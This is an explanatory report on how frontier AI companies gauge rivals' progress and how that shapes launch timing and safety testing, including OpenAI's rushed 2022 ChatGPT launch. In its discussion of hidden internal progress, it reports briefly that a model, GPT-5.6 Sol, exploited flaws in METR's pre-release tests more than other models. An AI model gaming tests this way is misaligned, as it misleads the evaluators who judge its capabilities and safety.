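# How estimates of rivals' progress affect release timing and safety testing at frontier AI companies

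## How a model gets released and why being first matters

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In December 2026 the main ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok, is gaining business customers quickly. Meta is building up its own models, and Chinese developers offer strong models that anyone can download and run. These companies compete for many of the same customers, and none can see what the others are training. A company choosing a launch date therefore relies partly on guesses about how far along its rivals are and when they will release their models.

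In a release race, each developer launches earlier than it otherwise would because it expects a rival to launch. Release races worry people mainly because they may weaken pre-release safety testing, the checks for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour that a developer makes before offering a model to users. Much of that testing has to wait until the model is nearly finished, when developers are also most tempted to release early.

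### From training to launch

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 illustrates most of the steps in releasing a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work.

A developer first trains the model on a vast body of text and other data, then by trial and error, rewarding it when it passes tests. Once the model works well enough, the developer's own staff start using it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company published on launch day, has a section on this internal deployment. Staff typically use such models for AI research, engineering, making training data and testing other models, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's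 coding product Codex, wrote that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, *Living One Model Ahead*, 2026). A company that delays a launch can therefore still benefit from using the model, although it gives up sales.

At the same time, the developer tests the model for the risks named in its safety framework, a published policy that also sets out the safeguards that must exist before it proceeds. Under its framework, OpenAI assigns each model a level for each kind of risk. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities, and High for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Sol fell below High on self-improvement. A worrying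 result can add work before a launch, because the required safeguards depend on what the tests find. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, and some have made certain promises conditional on what their rivals do.

Companies also invite outside organisations to test their models. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, gives unusually exact dates for its part in the testing. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model four days later, 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

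SecureBio found a fault even in that short window. It tested an early variant with the classifiers (separate programs that screen for biological misuse) switched off, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse. The variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused all along, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the fault, but the update restored the model's own refusals as a second layer of defence. If OpenAI had launched on 6 November, SecureBio would have had no time to test the versions it received that day.

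The company's executives make the launch decision. A tested model still needs a good deal of work before it can be released to the public. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls this work "schlep" and lists classifiers, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, communications, legal review and extra training for the things that ordinary customers want. Companies can also release a model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on the first day and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

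Executives can lengthen the release process. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its September launch because the model had triggered safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Later that month the company pulled another planned release, and Hale (2026) expected GPT-6.1 to be delayed in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

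Companies can also speed up parts of the process. A training run needs a certain amount of computing, but testing, repairing and retesting are easier to shorten. A company can give outside testers fewer days, skip retesting after a fix, or have them test a version that differs from the one it ships. Testing has no standard length. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, a figure that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) repeats. SecureBio's 22 days cover only one tester's share of one launch, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that testing time has fallen sharply.

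### What second place costs

*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by four researchers of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. The researchers estimated that each provider kept only 20% to 45% of its paying consumers for a year, and that switching rose around major releases. The card data exclude free users and company accounts, and don't show why customers switched. OpenAI still had the largest share more than three years after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. This is consistent with the idea that an early launch gives a company a lasting position, though OpenAI has also had good products since then.

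Business spending on AI models can shift within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 19 September it accounted for about 13% of the enterprise AI spending tracked by Ramp, a corporate expense platform, while Anthropic's Claude Fable accounted for about 8%, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

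The revenue at stake is also concentrated in a small share of customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in Ramp's data. Most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and their spending tends to rise and fall together. A launch that wins a rival a few hundred engineering departments can matter more than one that wins it thousands of small accounts.

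Investors also watch the spending data. Some told Reuters that Astra had made them reconsider Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI tools to companies, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Being first could also affect press attention, recruitment and morale. The first company to show a new ability gets the headlines, researchers like to work where the best model is, and staff who have spent a year on a system are disappointed when a competitor unveils something similar a week earlier. These effects are harder to measure, and without figures comparable to the spending data, anyone who gives them a large weight is relying mostly on intuition.

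This evidence shows that customers reward a better model, but it does not show that they would have rewarded the same model less if it had arrived two weeks later. An executive deciding whether to cut testing short needs to know the effect of such a delay.

### Why second place can be cheap

The business figures look steadier over a longer period. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses on Ramp paid for its products and 32.3% paid for OpenAI's. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the figures at 43.8% and 39.8% in August, the month before Astra's release. Kharazian put them at 44.8% and 40.6% in October, when Astra had been on sale for two months. Anthropic's lead had if anything grown slightly since August, from 4.0 points to 4.2.

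The two sets of numbers are compatible, because one measures spending and the other counts businesses that pay anything at all. A firm with accounts at both companies can move its work to the newer model and move it back a month later without ending either contract. Kharazian (2026) found that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, twice the share of a year before. This overlap makes spending easy to lose and easy to win back. Investors who spoke to Reuters expected the lead to pass repeatedly between the big developers as each released new models. Some doubted that Astra threatened Anthropic much, given how long large companies take to replace an established supplier.

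Latecomers can do well, too. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from about 4% to 6.3% in October alone. Many customers also do not need the best model. Some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the company-wide default, and in Ramp's August update frontier models handled 45% of tokens (the units of text by which suppliers charge), down from a peak of 53%. Still, frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October.

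Followers also learn from leaders. A launch shows competitors that something is possible and often hints at how to do it. Competitors can also use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers evidently take seriously the possibility that rivals will learn from what they disclose. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described its redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

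### The internal capability gap

Public launches reveal only part of what rival developers can do. The internal capability gap, which is the difference between what a developer's unreleased models can do and what its public models show, was wide in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones, and arguments over whether to release future frontier models at all. The sources are anonymous and some are advocating for a cause, but there is also public evidence of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

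The gap between companies' internal and public models may well widen. Patel points out that when progress speeds up, the same delay in months means a larger difference in ability, and that the work of a public release slows a company that would rather use its best model to build the next one. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One gave the risk of distillation as a reason to sell weaker versions. Interviewees also said that the pressure to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting could work against secrecy.

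A company cannot tell from a rival's silence how close the rival is to a launch. A competitor that has launched nothing for four months may have nothing ready, may be holding back a strong model on safety grounds, or may be a week from launch. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that a company's internal choices today determine which public systems exist later, and when, while outsiders cannot examine those choices. Even evaluators with far more access than a competitor has can remain uncertain about a model's ability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with access to a version without safety restraints and to the model's raw written reasoning. Its measurement of the model's ability still depended heavily on how it treated cheating, because Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup.

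In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh present a mathematical model of two competing firms. They show that mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain when each firm's progress stays hidden until deployment, since a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond.

### Capability, schedule and conduct

A developer can learn how good a rival's models are (capability), when the rival will launch (schedule), and whether it is testing, slowing or stopping (conduct). Every other company learned about capability from the Riemann proof, which showed that Anthropic had an unreleased model with extraordinary mathematical ability. They learned about schedule in September 2026, when Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra before its stock-market listing. They learned about conduct that same month, when OpenAI withdrew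 a planned release and so showed that it was willing to hold a model back.

One piece of news often carries more than one of these. Competitors also learned from OpenAI's withdrawal that they had more time, which they could use to test more thoroughly or to launch first.

Better information about rivals' progress could lengthen or shorten safety testing. It could prevent false alarms, such as when a developer cuts its testing by two weeks because of a mistaken rumour that a rival is about to launch. It could also reveal that rivals are closer than a company thought. A company that believed it was six months ahead might plan a long round of testing, then hurry when it learns that its lead is only three weeks. Both effects can occur at different companies in the same month. Accurate information should reduce the pressure to release quickly if developers usually overestimate their rivals, and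 increase it if they usually underestimate them.

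## How developers estimate one another's progress, and how accurate the estimates are

Whether developers overestimate or underestimate their rivals depends partly on where they get their information. Competitive intelligence is whatever a company learns or infers about a rival's capabilities, plans and conduct, by lawful means or through leaks. Much of it comes from reading launch documents, trying out competitors' products and talking to job applicants. An employee who tells a reporter about a delay may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, but a competitor who reads the article has done nothing wrong. The term doesn't cover copying a rival's files, breaking into its systems or paying its staff for secrets, and a company can learn a good deal without doing any of these.

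### Where the information comes from

Press reports and gossip are the quickest sources of news about schedules. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months. Three engineers at Google DeepMind blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding. Competitors could learn from this that Google was late and where its model was weak, but not when the model would be ready, which could still have been as soon as the following week. Staff with a grievance may also be more likely to talk, and Google was in a public dispute with its employees over defence contracts at the time. Gossip that reaches a competitor directly arrives even faster and is usually less detailed, like the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot that reached OpenAI in November 2022.

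People who change employer bring better information, but it is older. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki figures reported by Fortune (2026). New employees are not allowed to hand over documents or trade secrets, but they still remember which approaches failed. DeepMind delays this transfer of knowledge with noncompete clauses, which keep people from joining a competitor for a time. Former employees described restrictions of six months for staff on projects like Gemini and a year for senior researchers, TechSpot reported in 2025. Such clauses can be enforced in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, but California bans them. Knowledge of methods stays useful for longer than knowledge of launch schedules, most of which is worthless after six months. OpenAI,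 for example, released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, within eleven weeks of each other.

Rival developers also share investors, bankers and suppliers. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing initial public offerings (IPOs) and had turned to some of the same banks. Executives at both companies pressed their IPO advisers for insight into the other's plans, according to three people quoted in *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah. Some of the banks put up internal barriers between their deal teams to prevent leaks. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, lead underwriters for both companies, formed separate teams, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge of US AI IPOs... Wall Street Forms Separate Teams*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Bankers who had handled SpaceX's listing did not review the other two companies' preliminary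 documents, because SpaceX also has an AI business.

The banks mainly had to protect financial information and plans for the share sales, which relate only indirectly to model launches. Anthropic later considered releasing a new model before its listing, so a competitor who knew the listing date could have guessed when a launch was likely. Daily Sabah does not mention any adviser passing on a launch date. The advisers were not especially good at predicting the share sales either. As late as May, many expected OpenAI to take the first formal step, but Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later.

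Cloud companies and outside testers hear of launches early because they have work to do beforehand. SecureBio, for example, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its launch. Amazon and Google distribute Anthropic's models through their clouds, which makes Google a supplier to a company it competes with. These companies and testers normally have to keep what they learn confidential, and would lose business if they didn't. Even they may know only that a launch is probably some weeks away, since the developer can still change its plans.

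Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public platform without a name to test it with real users. Anyone can then measure its ability before launch, but they have to guess who made it. On 11 March 2026, a powerful free model called Hunter Alpha appeared anonymously on OpenRouter. A week later, *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) described speculation that it was the next system from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It was an early test build of a model by the electronics company Xiaomi, whose AI team then identified it (*Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, The Standard). A competitor that tested Hunter Alpha that week could have measured its ability quite well and still wrongly concluded that DeepSeek was about to launch.

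Traces in apps and code usually give shorter notice. Before customers can use a new model, its developer has to add the model's name to menus, price lists and software libraries, and enthusiasts search each update for these names. In August 2025 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, published and then removed a post describing GPT-5 shortly before OpenAI launched it. A name in the code suggests that the developer has begun preparing a product, though companies do drop products at that stage.

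Estimates of computing power extend much further into the future. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the construction of large data centres, which is hard to hide, because it gives early, concrete signs of how fast the capacity to develop AI is growing. But the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or serve paying customers, and some developers achieve more with fewer chips. DeepSeek's low-cost models set off a worldwide fall in technology shares in 2025 because they made investors doubt that American companies needed to spend so much on computing power.

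Companies get the most exact evidence of a rival's capabilities only on launch day, when the rival publishes benchmark scores and a system card. Around late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, which was public. Published scores have gaps, however, because nobody runs every model on every test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best result at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. In a review of that year's forecasts, Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if tested.

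Conduct is the hardest of the three to learn about through any of these channels. A competitor may learn that a launch has been delayed but not whether the company is using the time for safety testing. Delays also have other causes, as the DeepMind engineers' complaint about coding illustrates.

### Forecasts of capability

Executives don't publish their guesses about one another's progress, so most of the evidence on accuracy comes from people who forecast AI progress in general. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 of them made in a survey about 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest, a newsletter and website, and half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

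| Benchmark | Subject | Earlier score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

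The earlier scores leave out OpenAI's o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasting was easier than the table suggests for anyone who took o3 into account. The forecasts were still good for a fast-moving field, except the one for Cybench. The same people predicted revenue much less accurately. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

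Other groups' estimates were less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including AI experts, had expected progress to be slower. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) were the least accurate. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people three hours with 80% reliability. AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize) was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the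 median forecast.

Todd found that excessive optimism was mostly limited to the heads of AI companies, and that even they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A competitor could use this finding to adjust a rival chief executive's predictions, but it comes from one writer's reading of broad predictions about AI, and nobody has tested it on launch dates.

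These forecasts concern the best AI in the world, whoever makes it, while a launch decision depends on the gap between two particular companies. A company that underestimates the progress of AI as a whole may still estimate that gap about right, because its own models have probably beaten its expectations too. The underestimate becomes dangerous when the company corrects its view of its own progress, because it sees its unreleased models every day, but doesn't correct its view of everyone else's.

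### Forecasts of release dates

The simplest forecast is that a rival's release will soon follow a company's own. The head of the AI testing company Arena told Reuters that after each Anthropic release, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa" (quoted in Daily Sabah).

People also bet on release dates in prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. A contract there pays a dollar if the stated event happens by a deadline, so a price of 49 cents corresponds roughly to a 49% chance. In December 2025 traders gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. By March 2026 the chance had fallen to 21%, according to a list compiled by PredictMarketCap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the deadline, so the price had moved in the right direction. But one launch can't show whether 49% was a good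 estimate in December, because events with a 49% chance fail to happen about half the time.

A market price for a single deadline also combines two questions, whether a launch will happen and when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates them by comparing prices for several deadlines for the same event. The same method can be applied to a model launch. PredictMarketCap put the chance of GPT-5.5 launching by 30 April at 58%, and by 30 June at 89.3%. Dividing 58% by 89.3% gives a 65% chance that the model would launch by the end of April, if it launched by the end of June at all. Traders were close to certain that the model would launch but fairly unsure which month it would come out.

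Fan and colleagues applied this to Polymarket's contracts on geopolitical conflicts, and the results are discouraging for anyone trying to predict when a rival will launch. One day before the first report of an unscheduled event, such as a military strike or a ceasefire, prices favoured the right outcome in 56% of cases. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew, the figure was 100%. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. One day before an event, the earliest deadline that traders thought would more likely than not be met was typically 18 days too late. The researchers also tested warnings that an event would happen within seven days, which is close to what an executive wants to know about a competitor. When the threshold for a warning was low enough to catch half of the events, only about one warning in four was right.

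The study doesn't cover AI launches, and it isn't clear which of the events it does cover are most like one. A launch is like a military strike in that the company keeps the date secret and can move it, but more like a diplomatic meeting in that many people outside the company have to prepare for it. Traders predicted meetings, talks and calls much better than strikes, with a median price the day before of 97 cents, against 32 cents for strikes.

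Some people who bet on AI launch dates may have known them in advance. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on Thursday 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by the 13th, and four of them made over $13,000 together, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. That is small compared with the $10.1 million traded in a market on OpenAI's exact release day, as shown on the trading site Accrue. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper about detecting informed trading, lists several OpenAI launches among its suspected cases. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets but did not say what the trades were about, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which cites a Wired report.

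In a larger case, federal prosecutors allege that a Google engineer used confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket in late 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. The bets concerned Google's annual list of popular searches, not an AI model.

If insiders do trade, a competitor can infer what they know from a public price. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, the markets have courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal". There is little evidence for this in the conflict markets. Fan and colleagues found a small group of large accounts that profited from timing, apparently through skill, but following any group's trades did not help predict an event within days after accounting for current prices. They caution that timing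 profits alone are not evidence of inside knowledge.

No study seems to have compared a long run of forecasts of frontier model launches with the actual dates. No developer has published a record of its estimates of a rival's schedule and how accurate they were. Claims that companies generally expect rivals to launch earlier, or later, than they do are therefore based on anecdotes and on forecasts of other things.

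### AI systems as forecasters

Developers can now ask their own models to estimate rivals' progress. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's score relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie. The score was -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, -1.25 in spring 2026 and -0.26 that summer, and the summer difference was well within the range expected by chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July with its own benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes such programs, but had argued a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human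 forecasters.

The programs are also cheap. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one produced a researched forecast in five minutes for $8, so a company could update its estimate of every competitor each morning. The same essay warns that there is less evidence about how the programs do on long-term or very unusual questions. Whether a rival will launch a model within the next month is neither kind of question, which is encouraging. But a program that reads only public material can't account for a decision that a rival's executives have kept private or haven't made yet.

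*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that AI models predict scientific advances will come later than they do, with median errors ranging from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and neither was forecasting product launches. If the same bias applied to launches, a company relying on such forecasts would overestimate how long it had before a rival's launch.

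### Reading silence and hype

Even better forecasters would have to rely on evidence that the rival has partly chosen. Companies advertise their strengths and hide their weaknesses, so competitors see a biased sample of the facts. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company gives its rival a 30% chance of launching within a month. If developers about to launch drop public hints 40% of the time, and developers with nothing ready do so 10% of the time, a hint raises the estimate to 63%. If developers with nothing ready instead hint 30% of the time, because they want customers to wait for them, a hint raises the estimate only to 36%. A month without hints should change the estimate much less, lowering it to 22% in the first case and 27% in the second.

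In practice nobody knows these percentages, and observers can misjudge which facts a company would rather hide. Many of the forecasters in Epoch AI's review thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking invites scrutiny. That seems to be one reason they underestimated the published result by 20 points.

Revenue comparisons can also mislead, because companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models, even the part that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees in a memo that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. The memo was meant partly to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's growth, two people told Reuters. The accounting objection may have some merit, but employees who relied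 on the memo to judge Anthropic's progress were relying on someone with a reason to make the rival look smaller.

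## The rumour behind ChatGPT's launch, and why a weak rumour can move a date

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the best-documented case of a company changing a release date because of a rumour about a rival. For most of that year OpenAI had been working towards GPT-4, a much stronger model, and planned to release a public chatbot only when GPT-4 was ready. In mid-November its executives changed their minds and gave staff two weeks to launch one. Several journalists who interviewed people who worked there agree on this outline but give different reasons for the decision.

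### The two-week order

Kevin Roose described the decision to launch ChatGPT in a February 2023 New York Times article, which Khaleej Times republished. By November 2022, after months of testing, GPT-4 was nearly ready. OpenAI planned to release it early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that let people try it. Then an executive told staff to release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" within two weeks, which confused some of them. They updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of a 2020 model. They launched it thirteen days after the order, on 30 November, so the order must have come on about 17 November.

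Roose's sources gave two reasons for the change. Some executives worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. Executives also thought that quickly releasing something built on an old model would bring in feedback that could improve the new one.

Roose did not name the rivals, but Reuters named one, Anthropic, in June 2026, in the story that Daily Sabah carried, citing four people familiar with the matter. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", while the co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. Officials at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. One of the four people recalled the mood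 as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), also traces the order to rumours about Anthropic. Hao found that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release.

OpenAI's employees expected little from the launch. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had taken down another model, Galactica, after three days. Some staff thought people would find a chatbot built on a two-year-old model boring. Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

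### How much the rumour explains

Forbes gave a different explanation in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They returned to it in November because those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a surge of activity in AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of them had been "that enamored" of the chatbot.

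These motives could have acted together. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an extract from a 2025 article in The Atlantic, Altman hoped both to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. He went ahead although some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product.

The motives explain different parts of the decision, though. The failure of the other tools explains why OpenAI returned to the chatbot. The wish for feedback explains why it was willing to use an old model. That wish also gave it some reason to launch before GPT-4's release, but little reason to launch in two weeks rather than four. Fear of a rival explains the hurry much better.

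The evidence for the rumour itself comes from anonymous sources. Those who spoke to Reuters were recalling events from three and a half years earlier, and they could have overstated Anthropic's role because it had since become OpenAI's main competitor. But Roose reported the fear of being upstaged within three months of the launch, before Anthropic had a public chatbot. Hao's book and The Atlantic's reporting are not fully independent, because Hao co-wrote the magazine's 2023 account. We can be fairly confident that fear of a rival set the date, but somewhat less confident that Anthropic was the only rival OpenAI had in mind.

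### The chatbot that Anthropic was holding back

The rumour was right that Anthropic had a chatbot. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic* (2024), dates the decision to that summer, when Anthropic had roughly 50 employees and its staff were in awe of what they had made. ChatGPT came out about three months later.

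Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude on a podcast that NDTV reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After another company launched, Anthropic felt free to release Claude, he said, and "probably the world gained a few months". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He had been less certain of the delay's merits when he spoke to Perrigo, calling it probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

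These are the company's own explanations, and the decision helped its reputation because many people concerned with AI safety saw it as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. It is also hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. A 50-person company that launched a chatbot in August 2022 might not have matched ChatGPT's success, and if it had, it might not have had enough computing power to serve millions of users.

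OpenAI's information was therefore accurate about Anthropic's capability but wrong, or at least premature, about its schedule. OpenAI also lacked the most useful fact, which was that Anthropic was waiting for someone else to release first. Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. If OpenAI's executives had known this and believed it, the rumour should have worried them much less. But they would have had to trust a competitor that could change its mind at any time, and whose founders had left OpenAI less than two years before.

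Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. If launching a chatbot in 2022 had been exactly like that, no rumour would have mattered, because OpenAI would have launched as soon as it could. But OpenAI was prepared to wait for GPT-4 until it heard that a rival might not, and the launch date of a company in that position depends on what it believes about its rivals.

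### When a rumour is worth acting on

A simple rule describes when a company should launch early. Let p be the probability that a rival launches first if the company keeps to its planned date. Let L be the loss from being second, and c the loss from going early, which includes a weaker product and less time for testing. The company should launch early if pL > c, or equivalently if p > c/L.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that L is 10 and c is 2, in the same units, so that the company rushes only if it thinks a rival launch is more than 20% likely. In an ordinary period the chance is 5%, and the company waits. Suppose also that when a rival is about to launch, a rumour reaches the company 80% of the time. Whether a rumour raises the company's estimate above 20% then depends on how common false alarms are, meaning rumours that arrive when no launch is coming.

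In a hypothetical 1,000 periods, the rival launches in 50, and the company hears a rumour in 40 of those. If false alarms occur 10% of the time, the company also hears 95 false rumours in the other 950 periods. Since 40 of the 135 rumours are true, hearing one raises the chance of a rival launch from 5% to about 30%. That is above the threshold, so the company rushes every time it hears a rumour.

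| False alarms | Chance of a rival launch after a rumour | Periods in which the company rushes | Share of rushes that were for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 0% | none |
| 10% | 30% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 2% | 68% | 5.9% | 32% |

When the false-alarm rate is 30%, the company hears so many rumours that it rightly ignores them. As better intelligence lowers the rate past about 17%, the company abruptly goes from never rushing to rushing in 20% of periods, because the rumours are now credible enough to act on, although most are still wrong. Further improvement then reduces the rushing by removing most of the false rumours.

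The company's average loss per period, from both rushed launches and being beaten by a rival, falls at each step, from 0.50 to 0.37 and then to 0.22. It would therefore willingly pay for better intelligence even if that intelligence made it rush more. People outside the company may be worse off, because c includes only the company's own loss from a rushed launch and leaves out any harm to the public. In this example, reducing false alarms from 30% to 10% does more harm than good overall if each rushed launch harms outsiders by at least about 1, half the company's own loss.

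When c, the loss from launching early, is low, a company will act on much less reliable information. If c is 1 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 10%, and even the rumour with 30% false alarms is enough. OpenAI seems to have been close to this position in November 2022. The chatbot already existed and ran on an old model. Altman could present it as "an early demo" and "very much a research release", which made a disappointing product less embarrassing. The value of the feedback reduced the net loss further. The rumour didn't have to be convincing, because the executives already had other reasons to launch.

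OpenAI was choosing between launching at the end of November and waiting until roughly March, so it also had to consider the chance that Anthropic would launch at any time in those three and a half months or so. If a rival has a 5% chance of launching in any one month, it has a 16% chance of launching over that period. Hao's finding that Anthropic had no imminent release planned shows that the rumour was misleading about the next few weeks, but not that OpenAI could have waited until March without Anthropic launching first. Anthropic did release Claude in March, but by then ChatGPT had removed its main reason for holding Claude back.

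### When the rival reacts too

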